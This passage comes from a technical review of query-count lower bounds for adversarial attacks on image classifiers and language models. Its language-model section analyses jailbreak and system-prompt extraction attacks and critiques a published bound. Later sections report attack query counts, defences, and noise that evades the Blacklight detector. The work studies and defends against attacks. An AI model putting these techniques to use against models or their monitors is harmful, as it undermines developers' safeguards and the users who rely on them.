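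The second construction by Garg and colleagues, which always returns a label, avoids the attack in another way. Its classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs, so V starts at zero and the attacker has no existing errors to exploit.

The exponential bounds for convex classes apply to an attacker who needs a near-minimal change. The attack here guarantees only a change that is small compared with d, even if changing a single coordinate would have been enough.

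### Other distances and dependent coordinates

Etesami and colleagues extend the attack to distance measures that count changes to some coordinates more heavily than others, and to Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent draws from a bell curve, with changes measured in the ℓ1 norm. The number of heads in d coin tosses nearly follows a bell curve, so they represent each coordinate by d coins and the whole input by d². Concentration of measure for d² coins means that turning over on the order of d of them is enough, ignoring logarithms. Turning over one coin moves a coordinate by about 1/√d, so the total ℓ1 change is on the order of √d, while a typical Gaussian input has an ℓ1 norm of order d.

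The result is weaker under ℓ2. Gaussian coordinates are rarely large, so changing about √d of them moves the input an ℓ2 distance of about d^(1/4), again ignoring logarithms. Concentration of measure implies that an error exists much closer, at a distance that does not grow with d. There is a similar gap on a sphere of radius 1, where the attack needs a budget of about d^(−1/4) although errors lie within about d^(−1/2). For d = 500, these distances are about 0.21 and 0.045. At budgets between the two, this theorem does not rule out a large lower bound, although particular classifiers may still be easy to attack, as the random cap studied by Głuch and Urbanke is.

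None of these results covers the ℓ∞ norm, which many image attacks use. An attack that changes few coordinates may have to change each by a large amount.

The method also works when each coordinate depends on earlier ones, but the altered input may then differ from the original in more coordinates than the attacker chose to change. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody adapted the method from attacks on coin-tossing protocols, in which parties speak in turn and an attacker corrupts a few of them to try to control the outcome. When the attacker replaces one message, the later parties respond to the new one, and their changed messages do not count against the attacker's budget. In an attack on an image, however, every changed pixel counts, and if changing one means redrawing all the later ones to match, the final image may look nothing like the original.

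Independence is more plausible when the coordinates are training examples. Both papers apply the method to attacks on training, where the attacker replaces some examples with other correctly labelled ones. Suppose a deterministic learner trains on 50,000 independently drawn images, and a certain test image would be misclassified for 5.6% of such training sets. By the formula above, replacing about 540 examples on average is enough to make the error almost certain. Each query is a complete training run, so carrying out the attack this way would take an enormous amount of computation.

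### How far this is from images

The pixels of a photograph or a handwritten digit are strongly dependent. If one pixel of a digit is white, its neighbours probably are too. An attacker who drew each MNIST pixel independently, with the right frequencies for its position, would get a speckled blur that is not a digit and so has no true label. The classifier's error rate on real digits then gives no information about the starting value of V.

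The attacker could instead fill in the unsettled pixels so that the whole picture looks like a real digit. V would then start at the true error rate, but the proof would face the problem with dependent coordinates, because the attacker has to keep nearly all the original pixels and those may no longer fit the ones it has changed. Etesami and colleagues therefore say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images or voice.

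Even if the theorem applied to MNIST, its guarantee would be loose. It would let the attacker change 28 of an image's 784 pixels, or 3.6%, and each could go from black to white. That is enough to add a stroke nine pixels long and three wide, which could turn a 1 into a 7. The true label would then change too, and under the definition in both papers, the attack succeeds only if the classifier gets the new label wrong.

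The figure of 28 is also for an error rate near one half. For the MNIST network with a 0.7% error rate that Gilmer and colleagues measured, the formula's upper bound is an average of 88 changed pixels. If all of them went from black to white, the ℓ2 change would be 9.4. That network's errors were 1.3 away on average, much closer than this theorem would guarantee.

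## Language models: bits revealed per reply

The attackers discussed so far had to make a small change to a given input. Someone attacking a language model can usually write any text, so there is no perturbation budget and no boundary distance. In October 2025, Masahiro Kaneko and Timothy Baldwin proposed a lower bound for this setting in *Bits Leaked per Query* that depends only on how much each reply reveals.

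They treat an attack as an attempt to infer a hidden property T. This could be whether the model will comply with a forbidden request, or the text of the secret instructions its developer has given it. Each query returns a reply Z. To bring the probability of failure down to β, they claim, every attacker needs at least

log₂(1/β) / I

queries, where I is the mutual information between T and one reply.

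Mutual information is the average amount by which a reply reduces the attacker's uncertainty about T, measured as entropy. Suppose T is equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a reply reports T correctly 90% of the time. After one reply, the attacker is 90% sure of T and the remaining entropy is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. A reply that is always correct carries 1 bit, and one that is correct half the time carries none. For β = 0.01, log₂(1/β) is 6.64, so with 90% accurate replies the formula gives a minimum of 12.5 queries.

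### The experiment

Kaneko and Baldwin tested the formula on seven models from 2024 and 2025: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three sizes of OLMo 2 and two versions of Llama 4. They tried three kinds of attack: extracting the developer's instructions, getting harmful answers that safety training should prevent (jailbreaks), and recovering text that the model had supposedly unlearned. They ran only jailbreaks on GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1.

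The attacker saw the answer alone, the answer with the model's probabilities for each token (a word or part of a word), the answer with the model's visible reasoning, or all three. Each attack could use up to 2,000 queries. A jailbreak succeeded if an automatic classifier flagged the reply as harmful, and the other attacks succeeded if they closely reproduced the hidden text.

Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker could see only the answer, about a hundred when token probabilities were added, and a few dozen when the reasoning was visible. According to the paper's conclusion, the median for jailbreaks fell from "thousands of queries to tens", which is hard to reconcile with a cap of 2,000 queries.

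They then plotted the logarithm of the number of queries against the logarithm of I. If doubling I halves the number of queries, the slope is −1. For adaptive attacks, which use earlier replies to choose the next query, the average slope for each model was between −0.97 and −1.03. For non-adaptive attacks, which only tried paraphrases of a starting request, it was between −0.32 and 0.26. No adaptive attack needed fewer queries than the formula's minimum.

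This fit is weaker evidence than it looks. Because I is hard to measure, Kaneko and Baldwin estimated it by training a neural network on the replies and on labels saying whether the attack had succeeded. They define success as a function of the reply, so if the answer text alone determines it, adding token probabilities cannot increase I. Yet their estimate rose by about half a bit when they added probabilities or reasoning. The estimates probably depend in part on how easily the network could predict success from each kind of signal.

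A slope near −1 can also arise without any inference. Suppose an attacker keeps trying, and each try succeeds with the same small probability. If that probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 30, the average number of tries falls from 1,000 to 30, while the entropy of the success label rises from 0.011 to 0.21 bits. On a log-log plot of tries against entropy, the slope is about −1.2.

### Where the proof fails

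The theorem fails in the simplest case. If T is equally likely to be yes or no and the reply reveals it exactly, I is 1 bit and one query is enough. But the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for β = 0.01 and 20 for β = 10⁻⁶.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, which limits how uncertain an attacker can still be if it usually guesses correctly. *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026) writes it out in full. If T has K possible values and the attacker guesses wrong with probability P, the remaining entropy is at most

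H(P) + P · log₂(K − 1),

where H(P) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P.

If T is equally likely to be yes or no and P = 0.01, the attacker's remaining uncertainty is at most 0.08 bits, so the replies must together have supplied at least 0.92 bits. As β shrinks, this requirement rises towards 1 bit, which is the entropy of T and therefore the most an attacker can learn about it.

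Kaneko and Baldwin correctly note that the remaining uncertainty is less than log₂(1/β), or 6.64 bits in this example, but their conclusion that the replies must supply at least 6.64 bits does not follow. It treats an upper limit on what the attacker still doesn't know as a lower limit on what the attacker has to learn. It also requires 6.64 bits of information about a property that contains only one.

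*Mirage* (2026) avoids this mistake. It describes a defence against attackers who time a language model's replies to learn what is in its cache, and it limits the total information revealed about a secret bit, over any number of queries, to the entropy of that bit.

The proof has a second gap. It adds up the information from successive replies using a limit based on the attacker's initial beliefs, but later replies can exceed that limit. Suppose T is "yes" only 1% of the time, and replies are again 90% accurate. The first reply reveals about 0.025 bits. If later replies bring the attacker to even odds, the next one reveals 0.53 bits, about 20 times as much. *Mirage* points out that a limit on information per reply has to hold for every prior belief.

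When T has many possible values, a corrected version of the argument gives a useful bound. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) measures how much a model's outputs reveal about a hidden number, which has about 3.32 bits of entropy per digit, or 19.9 bits for six digits. If no reply can reveal more than half a bit, whatever the attacker already knows, Fano's inequality implies that finding a six-digit number with 99% reliability takes at least 40 queries. The original formula gives a valid but weak bound of 14. Once β falls below about one in a million, the original formula no longer follows from Fano's inequality in this case either.

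Even when applied correctly, Fano's inequality gives only a limit. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) notes that this limit cannot predict how well a real attack will do.

### The law for noisy replies

If replies are noisy, an attacker needs more queries to be more certain. The number grows with log(1/β) divided by a relative entropy, not by the mutual information.

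Suppose T is yes or no, and replies are 90% accurate. Each "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by 9, and each "no" divides them by 9. If the truth is "yes", the logarithm of the odds therefore rises on average by

D = 0.9 · log₂ 9 − 0.1 · log₂ 9 ≈ 2.5 bits

per reply. This average is the relative entropy between the replies the attacker would see if T were "yes" and those it would see if T were "no". To be wrong at most once in 100 times, the attacker needs odds of 99 to 1, or about 6.6 bits. It gets there at 2.5 bits per reply, not 0.53.

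In the table, the attacker repeats a question until one answer leads by enough that the probability of error is at most 1%.

| Accuracy of replies | Mutual information I (bits) | Relative entropy D (bits) | Formula's minimum | Queries needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | infinite | 6.6 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 3.7 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.79 | 35 | 9.9 |
| 55% | 0.0072 | 0.029 | 920 | 225 |

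The attacker also needs fewer queries than the formula gives if it has to fix the number in advance. When replies are 90% accurate, a majority vote over five is wrong only 0.9% of the time. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) explains that the number of replies needed for tests of this kind depends on the Hellinger divergence, another measure of how much the two distributions differ.

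When replies are very noisy, D is about four times I. The number of queries needed is then still inversely proportional to I, as Kaneko and Baldwin found, but their formula gives about four times too many.

The attack in the table is a version of the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test to argue that their bound is tight. The test actually contradicts their bound, but this is hard to see because they treat I and D as equal up to a factor of at most 2. For a fair yes or no, D is always at least twice I, so for small β the test needs at most about half the queries their theorem requires.

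For a property with K equally likely values, the number of queries needed on average is roughly

log₂(K)/C + log₂(1/β)/D

when β is small. C is the most information that one reply can carry, whatever the attacker already believes, and D is the largest relative entropy between the replies for any two values of T. Burnashev proved this law in 1976 for a sender and receiver communicating over a noisy channel. Berlin, Nakiboğlu and colleagues, in *A Simple Converse of Burnashev's Reliability Function*, give a simpler proof that explains the two terms. The receiver first works out which message is probably correct, which takes about log₂(K)/C uses of the channel, and then spends the rest confirming it.

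An attacker has no sender who knows T and chooses helpful inputs. In *Active sequential hypothesis testing*, Naghshvar and Javidi (2013) study someone who must choose each query without knowing T, and they prove a lower bound with the same two leading terms. This bound is not always achievable, because the query that best separates one pair of values may be useless for another. They also explain why the proof needs two measures of uncertainty. Entropy limits how fast the attacker can narrow down the possibilities, but it approaches zero as the answer becomes nearly certain. The logarithm of the odds can keep growing, so it determines how many more queries the attacker needs for extra confidence.

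If a single reply can rule out a value completely, D is infinite and the second term disappears. Suppose a model refuses to answer nine times out of ten and otherwise states T truthfully, so that each reply carries 0.1 bits on average. An attacker who keeps asking learns T after ten queries on average and is never wrong. But the formula gives a minimum of 66 queries for β = 0.01 and 199 for β = one in a million.

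*Bits Leaked per Query* also describes a sharp transition that doesn't follow from the theorem or from the correct law. In this transition, an attacker needs about 1/β queries if replies reveal almost nothing, but only log(1/β) once they reveal a small fixed amount. For a yes-or-no property, the number of queries actually grows with log(1/β) as long as each reply reveals something, however little. If replies reveal nothing, no number of queries helps.

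### Learning a property and getting a result

Replacing I with D fixes the bound for an attacker who wants to learn something, but the goal of a jailbreak is to force a particular output. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) distinguishes attackers with that goal from those who piece together forbidden information over many replies, and it uses an information limit to defend against the second group.

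An attacker can succeed without learning anything. If a request gets a harmful answer 90% of the time, independently on each try, sending it twice succeeds at least once 99% of the time. The formula still gives a lower bound of at least 14 queries, because the success label has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

Knowing that an attack exists may not help either. With the 128-bit secret tag described earlier, the attacker knows that every input has an adversarial example but still needs about 10^38 queries for an even chance of finding one.

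How much an attacker must learn about a model to produce a working request depends on how often a fixed request would work. As in the counting argument of the first section, let p be the largest share of possible models that any one request defeats. A generalised version of Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound on the information the attacker needs about which model it faces. If p is one in a million, 99% reliability requires at least 19.6 bits. If p is one half, the bound is about 0.92 bits. The success label used in the experiment does not measure this information, because it records whether an attempt worked and not which requests would work against which models.

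### Later versions and uses

The final version of the paper, published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, removes from its general setup the assumption that queries are independent. It keeps a narrower version of that assumption for properties with more than two values. The theorem, its proof and the experimental results are unchanged.

*Spore* (2026), which describes an attack that extracts personal data from the memory of AI agents, also uses the formula unchanged. It reports that on GPT-5.4 the logarithm of the failure rate falls by more than 1 bit per query, and interprets this as a sign that each reply reveals a lot of information. But repeating independent tries has the same effect whenever a single try succeeds more than half the time. *Spore* reports a success rate of 69% against GPT-5.4 in the setting where the attacker has the least access. If tries succeeded independently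 at that rate, the logarithm of the failure rate would fall by 1.7 bits per try, even if the attacker ignored every reply.

MBZUAI's *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from Kaneko and Baldwin's university, recommends the formula to companies deciding how much their models should reveal and how many queries to allow. It acknowledges that the estimates of I are approximate, and that response times and caching may reveal more. But the formula can mislead a company even if the estimate of I is exact. With 0.1 bits per reply and a limit of 60 queries, the formula implies that no attacker can reach 99% reliability, yet an attacker with that limit would fail less than once in 1,000 attempts against the model that refuses nine times out of ten.

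## Whether the bounds limit attacks on trained networks

The first label-only attack on trained image classifiers needed more than 100,000 queries to find near-minimal changes to ImageNet images. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) reports that later attacks need ten to a thousand times fewer. A lower bound that holds for trained networks cannot exceed the lowest of these counts for the same goal.

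### Current query counts

The table covers attackers who accept any wrong label and keep their changes within a fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. The results with a limit of 10,000 queries per image come from *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026). It compares Square Attack, which adds coloured squares at random and keeps those that help, with its own attack, RIBA, which trains a small model of the target's scores for each image. The results with a limit of 1,000 come from *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026). The label-only results come from *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, which compares a new attack, DPAttack, with earlier ones such as ADBA.

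| Network | Replies | Budget | Attack | Query limit | Success | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.031 | Square Attack | 10,000 | 100% | 147 | 67 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.031 | RIBA | 10,000 | 100% | 107 | 50 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 1,000 | 99.4% | 112 | not given |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Scores | ℓ2, 1.0 | Square Attack | 1,000 | 87.8% | 466 | not given |
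| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Scores | ℓ∞, 0.05 | Square Attack | 1,000 | 99.5% | 134 | not given |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Labels | ℓ∞, 0.05 | ADBA | 5,000 | 100% | 249 | 102 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Labels | ℓ∞, 0.05 | DPAttack | 3,000 | 100% | 180 | 39 |

The means and medians cover only the images on which the attack succeeded, so a weak attack can look efficient. In the label-only tests with a limit of 5,000 queries, the older attack HopSkipJump averaged 210 queries and RayS averaged 522, but HopSkipJump fooled the network on 21% of images and RayS on all of them.

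A few difficult images also raise the means far above the medians. Against a large CLIP model, which matches images with text, DPAttack had a median of 103 queries and a mean of 1,555, and it needed a limit of 40,000 queries per image to succeed on every image.

DPAttack, which sees only the labels a model returns, needs a median of 39 queries against ResNet-50. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) says that attacks that see scores need dozens of queries and attacks that see only labels need thousands, but the second figure no longer holds for ResNet-50. Against Google's commercial image-labelling service, DPAttack succeeded on every test image with an average of 19 queries, which would cost about five cents at the 2018 price mentioned earlier.

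Attacks succeed less often on adversarially trained networks, which see adversarial examples during training. With up to 1,000 queries, DPAttack fooled one such network on 21% of CIFAR-10 images and another on 48.5% of ImageNet images, with medians of 83 and 90 queries. The query limit probably doesn't explain the failures on the other images. Krone and colleagues report that RIBA can match white-box attacks on an adversarially trained model, so many of those images may have no adversarial example within the allowed perturbation size.

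Some published counts do not belong in the table because the attacker had a different kind of budget. *STROKE* (2026) reports an average of 56 queries on CIFAR-10, but its attack covers about 5% of the image instead of changing every pixel slightly. *Contract And Conquer* (Chistyakova and Pautov, 2026) fixes the number of queries and measures how far the misclassified image is from the original. With about 300 queries to a CIFAR-10 network that returned only labels, its attack found errors at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.061, about twice the usual budget of 0.031.

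### The theorems at the same dimensions

| Lower bound | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) | Does it apply to these attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex classes: a change at most twice the smallest possible, in ℓ2 | 6 × 10^191 | 2 × 10^9403 | No, they accept any change within the budget |
| Hidden pocket of errors, r/ε = 0.1 | 4.7 million | 7 × 10^326 | Only if all errors are in the pocket and scores are flat |
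| Dip in flat scores, Lε/γ = 1.01 | 2 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^650 | Only if scores are flat |
| Learning every gradient sign, d/log₂(d + 1) | 266 | 8,752 | No, they succeed without most of the signs |
| Flat boundary, labels, r/ε = 0.1, even chance | 26 | 1,091 | Yes, if the direction is random |
| Linear margin, scores, d(r/ε)² with r/ε = 0.1 | 31 | 1,505 | Yes, if the direction is random |
| Accuracy theorem, log₂(η/(3Cδ)) with C = η = 1 | 3 | 1 | No, it concerns half the possible damage to a population |

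The last row uses error rates of 5% for CIFAR-10 and 20% for ImageNet, which are typical of the networks above.

The two bounds for a flat boundary and a linear margin concern the same goal as the attacks, but they depend on r/ε, and the table's value of 0.1 is only an example. The measurements for DPAttack allow a rough estimate of r/ε for ResNet-50. Random noise first changed the label at a median ℓ2 distance of about 47. If the boundary were flat, its nearest point would be about 575 times closer, at r ≈ 0.08. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 19.4, so r/ε is about 0.004. At that ratio, both formulas give a lower bound of only three or four queries.

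This estimate is crude, because the attackers redrew the noise until it produced an error, and a network with 1,000 classes has many boundaries. If the nearest boundary were four times as far away, the formulas would give 34 queries with labels and 42 with scores, close to what the best attacks use. The measurements are therefore consistent with these two bounds, but requiring a few dozen queries would not prevent an attack.

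### Whether errors are isolated

The exponential bounds for a fixed budget assume that errors are confined to a small region and that queries outside it give no clue to its location. Label-only attacks on trained networks depend on errors being more widespread and providing such clues. Like the attack by Ilyas and colleagues, they typically start from a distant point that the network already misclassifies and work back towards the original image. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) speeds up this search with momentum from earlier steps. If the only errors near an image were in an isolated pocket, following a boundary found far away would not lead the attacker to them.

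Random noise changed ResNet-50's label at a distance of 47, more than twice what the budget allows. An attacker who must stay within the budget would rarely find an error with random noise, but one who can query anywhere finds a starting point almost immediately.

Scores also help an attacker find errors. Javeri and colleagues tested a defence that returns misleading scores while keeping the predicted label. On CIFAR-10, it reduced Square Attack's success rate within 1,000 queries from 99.4% to 30.7%, so the attack had relied on accurate scores for most images. The attacks that still succeeded took 11 queries on average. For those images, errors must be common enough within the perturbation budget that an attacker can find one with almost no guidance.

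The difficult images in the CLIP test are the best candidates for isolated errors. About 7.5% of them resisted attack for 6,000 queries, but attacks succeeded on all of them within 40,000, far below the exponential bounds for dimensions this large.

### Whether gradients are unpredictable

The estimate d(r/ε)² assumes that the nearest error is equally likely to lie in any direction. An attacker with a better first guess needs fewer queries, and DPAttack derives one from the image itself, without queries or a surrogate network. It measures how strongly each spatial frequency varies across the image and builds a perturbation with the same mix of frequencies. On ResNet-50, this perturbation reached a wrong label at a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for random Gaussian noise.

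The DPAttack paper attributes this to a match between the frequencies that vary most in natural images and those to which networks are most sensitive. For a vision transformer, the correlation between variation and sensitivity was 0.81 in brightness and about 0.9 in colour. For ResNet-50, it was above 0.9 in colour but only 0.03 in brightness, to which networks are much more sensitive. The match therefore does not fully explain why the guess works well on ResNet-50.

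RIBA exploits smoothness more directly. For ImageNet, it designs a 32-by-32-pixel perturbation and enlarges it to the size of the image, so it searches 3,072 dimensions instead of 150,528. Against a vision transformer, its median was still 22.5% lower than that of the best earlier attack in the comparison.

The gradients are not smooth. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* reports that among the largest 2% of gradient entries, the sign changes roughly every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in transformers. Smooth perturbations cannot match this pattern, but they succeed when the boundary is close because they then need only a small cosine similarity with the gradient. They may save fewer queries when the boundary is farther away, as in adversarially trained networks.

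### Whether the training set hides the errors

Głuch and Urbanke's entropy theorem relies on the attacker's uncertainty about the training run. Its bound is at most log₂(1/P), where P is the largest share of training runs on which one fixed perturbation rule succeeds. Any rule that succeeds on a share ρ of runs therefore caps the bound at

log₂(1/ρ).

If ρ is 0.5, the theorem cannot guarantee that an attacker needs more than one query. It can guarantee ten only if every fixed rule fails on at least 99.9% of runs. Transfer attacks provide fixed rules, because an attacker can make adversarial examples on its own network without querying the target.

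Published transfer rates usually give the share of inputs on which a network fails, while ρ is a share of training runs. One can be converted into the other. Suppose a rule fools networks on an average share a of inputs. On any run the share is at most 1, and on the runs where the rule fails to fool the network on half of all inputs, it is below one half. So a is at most ρ + (1 − ρ)/2, which gives

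ρ ≥ 2a − 1.

An average transfer rate of 75% is therefore enough to reduce the entropy bound to one query. This argument does not constrain ρ when the rate is below 50%.

In *Defense That Attacks* (2025), adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained vision transformer reduced another vision transformer's accuracy to 11.95%. If an 88% error rate were typical across training runs, ρ would be at least 0.76 and the entropy bound would be below half a query. But this result is for one pair of models, and ρ concerns many runs of a single training procedure. The same study found that adversarial examples made on adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made on ordinary networks, including to other architectures. A developer who publishes a robust network may therefore help people attack other networks.

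*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) comes closer to the definition, because its attackers retrained the target model with a different random seed. Adversarial examples made on one retrained model transferred well, and an attack using several retrained models was nearly as effective as a direct attack on the target. But the inputs were files and the budget limited the number of changed bytes, so the results do not give ρ for image classifiers.

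DPAttack's first guess is a fixed rule in the required sense because it depends only on the image. Its median distance is 0.069, so with a budget of 0.069 the rule would fool ResNet-50 on about half of the images, provided that going past the boundary does not restore the correct label. The basic definition of query complexity requires success on only half of all inputs, so the attacker would need no queries. The rule was tested on only one trained ResNet-50, but it uses nothing specific to that network, and there is no obvious reason why it would fail after another training run. The result does not carry over to the usual budget of 0.05, where a version of DPAttack tuned in advance succeeded on 20.5% of images within five queries.

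A universal perturbation, which adds the same change to every image, is an even simpler fixed rule. RayS starts from one, adding the same amount to every colour value. On ResNet-50, this change had to reach a median size of 0.533, more than ten times the usual budget, before it caused an error. This result is weak evidence about universal perturbations in general, because nobody had optimised this one to fool networks.

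Researchers could measure ρ directly by training many networks in the same way, fixing one rule and counting the networks on which it does at least half the possible damage. No one has yet done this at the standard budgets. The transfer results make a useful entropy bound for image networks unlikely, but they don't rule it out.

### A guaranteed number of rounds

Chistyakova and Pautov claim that their method, Contract and Conquer, is guaranteed to find an adversarial example for a black-box model within a fixed number of rounds. If this guarantee held for every classifier with an adversarial example, it would contradict the bounds for hidden errors.

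The attacker first queries the target on the image under attack and the images closest to it in a random sample, about 300 inputs in total. It trains a small surrogate network to give the same labels, runs a white-box attack on the surrogate and tries the result on the target. If the target still gives the correct label, the attacker adds the failed candidate to the training data, retrains the surrogate and searches again in a smaller region around that candidate. The radius of the new region is t times the distance between the last two candidates, with t = 0.99 in the experiments.

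Let L be the fastest rate at which any of the surrogate's scores can change, with distance measured in ℓ∞. Let c be half the margin by which the surrogate gets every training point right. The method then succeeds after at most about

ln(Lε/c) / ln(1/t)

rounds. With ε = 0.125, c = 0.25 and L = 100, that is 390 rounds.

To derive the formula, suppose a candidate has just failed. The retrained surrogate labels that point correctly with a margin of at least 2c, so its label cannot change within c/L of the point. The search region keeps shrinking, and after 390 rounds its radius is below c/L, so the surrogate has no adversarial example left in the region. But the lemma assumes that the attack on the surrogate succeeds in every round, so the target must have been fooled before then.

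This argument uses no property of the target. It would also apply to a classifier that gives the correct label everywhere within the budget, which leaves no adversarial examples to find. Every candidate then fails, and eventually the attack on the surrogate fails too, which violates the lemma's main assumption. The same can happen with a classifier whose errors depend on a 128-bit secret tag. The lemma therefore does not contradict the lower bounds, because this assumption rules out the cases in which they apply.

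Chistyakova and Pautov call two of their assumptions "practically verifiable": that the surrogate fits its training data with the required margin, and that the attack on the surrogate succeeds. An attacker can check both after each round, but cannot know before starting that they will hold for 390 rounds, because that depends on the target's replies.

The limit on L is easier to satisfy. Computing L exactly for a network is hard, but multiplying the bounds for each layer gives an upper bound. A loose bound adds few rounds because L appears inside a logarithm, and even L = 1,000,000 gives only 1,306 rounds. Every surrogate trained during the attack must also satisfy the limit, so the attacker has to enforce it in training, which may make it harder for the surrogate to fit the data.

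The experiments do not test the guarantee. On ImageNet, the attacker had about 500 queries and used 300 of them for the first surrogate. At ten candidates per round, the remaining queries allowed about 20 rounds. The formula guarantees success that soon only if L is within about 22% of the smallest value at which the surrogate could have any adversarial example within the budget. In the label-only test on ResNet-50, the average change was 0.153, larger than the stated search radius of 0.125, so some of the successes lie outside the region that the lemma covers.

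The method did well as a practical attack. In the same test, the errors that HopSkipJump found were 0.361 away on average, and those that GeoDA, another label-only attack, found were 0.180 away. All of these methods had a success rate of 100% because an error at any distance counted as a success.

### Defences that alter the scores

A defender could try to make one of the premises true, for example by returning scores that no longer lead to errors. But if the labels stay the same, the attacker can ignore the scores, so the defence cannot force more queries than a label-only attack needs. On ResNet-50 with a perturbation budget of 0.05, DPAttack needs a median of 39 queries.

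The defence tested by Javeri and colleagues keeps the predicted label but changes the other information so that the apparent slope points away from the true one. It increases computing time by about 15%. On CIFAR-10, it cut SignHunter's success rate from 99% to 14.5%, and Square Attack's under an ℓ2 budget from 87.8% to 4.2%. On a defended ImageNet ResNet-50, SignHunter succeeded on 20.2% of images within 1,000 queries. The defence would not affect DPAttack, which fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images with the same budget and query limit.

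On a vision transformer, they also tried two attacks meant for defended models. One averages repeated replies, and the other changes direction when progress stalls. These fooled the defended model on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, but the ordinary Square Attack had fooled it on 33.8%. Averaging could not have helped, because the defence always gives the same reply to the same query. So these tests do not show how well the defence would withstand an attack designed for it.

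*Dashed Line Defense* has a similar problem. Its defence puts many small jumps in the relation between true and reported margins, so a lower reported margin may belong to a worse candidate. *Dashed Line Defense* tests it against four versions of Square Attack with 2,500 queries and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The table gives the accuracy of WideResNet-50, an ImageNet network, on images it originally classified correctly.

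| Attacker's tactic | No defence | Noise on inputs | Reversed slopes (AAA-linear) | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Square Attack | 1.6% | 53.3% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Changes direction when stuck | 5.9% | 55.7% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Accepts some worse candidates, at a fixed rate | 36.4% | 53.1% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Accepts some worse candidates, less often over time | 58.1% | 56.2% | 61.9% | 60.9% |

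The second row shows why tests against informed attackers matter. AAA-linear, an earlier defence that reverses the slope of the scores, looks as good as Dashed Line Defense until the attacker also reverses direction.

The last row gives the lowest accuracy for Dashed Line Defense, 60.9%, which the paper treats as its worst case. But the same tactic leaves an undefended network at 58.1%. Accepting worse candidates so often makes the attack weak even without a defence, so we learn little about the defence from this result.

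The paper also proves that an ordinary score-based search almost always fails against a randomised version of the defence, even with unlimited queries. The search succeeds with probability at most 1 in 512 if each step changes the margin by at most a tenth of the distance between jumps and each reply has an even chance of misleading the attacker. This theorem covers only one search procedure, so it is not a lower bound on query complexity. The paper notes that label-only attacks are unaffected.

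Noise on the inputs can change labels as well as scores, so it can also hinder label-only attacks, but it lowers accuracy somewhat. In the test above, the noise made the network misclassify 4.2% of the images even without an attack. Javeri and colleagues found that with a smaller amount of noise on CIFAR-10, Square Attack still succeeded on 80.5% of images under an ℓ∞ limit. Głuch and Urbanke's universal defence adds randomness and has a proven guarantee, but for CIFAR-10 the guarantee covers only changes too small to make in an ordinary image.

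### Detecting and limiting queries

A defender can also look for series of similar queries and block whoever sends them. This doesn't satisfy any of the theorems' assumptions, but it directly limits the number of queries, q. Blacklight, a detector of this kind, compares fingerprints of recent inputs. In the tests of *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, it caught at least 95% of the runs of six earlier attacks, typically within 11 queries, and about three quarters of ordinary DPAttack runs. It caught none of the DPAttack runs that added random noise to their queries, and these fooled a vision transformer on 43% of images within 100 queries.

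*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports better results for detection. It tests versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary Attack adapted to avoid detection, most of which never succeeded. The most successful ones fooled the classifier in 35% and 55% of cases, with averages of 23,075 and 41,073 queries, and added so much noise that the authors consider the attack pointless. Detection can therefore make some attacks need far more queries, but these two already needed many without it.

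Some services penalise certain queries more than others. Salmani and colleagues give the example of an attacker trying to get banned images past a social network's filter. About half the queries in a typical label-only attack trigger the filter, so if the network suspends an account after ten violations, the attacker loses it after about 20 posts. The attacker can instead choose queries that are less likely to trigger the filter. When the penalty for a flagged query is 1,000 times that for an unflagged one, ordinary binary search for the boundary incurs about 2.5 times the total penalty of a search that accounts for the difference.

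A query limit has to be very low to stop the best current attacks. On ResNet-50, the version of DPAttack tuned in advance found adversarial examples for 37% of images within ten queries.
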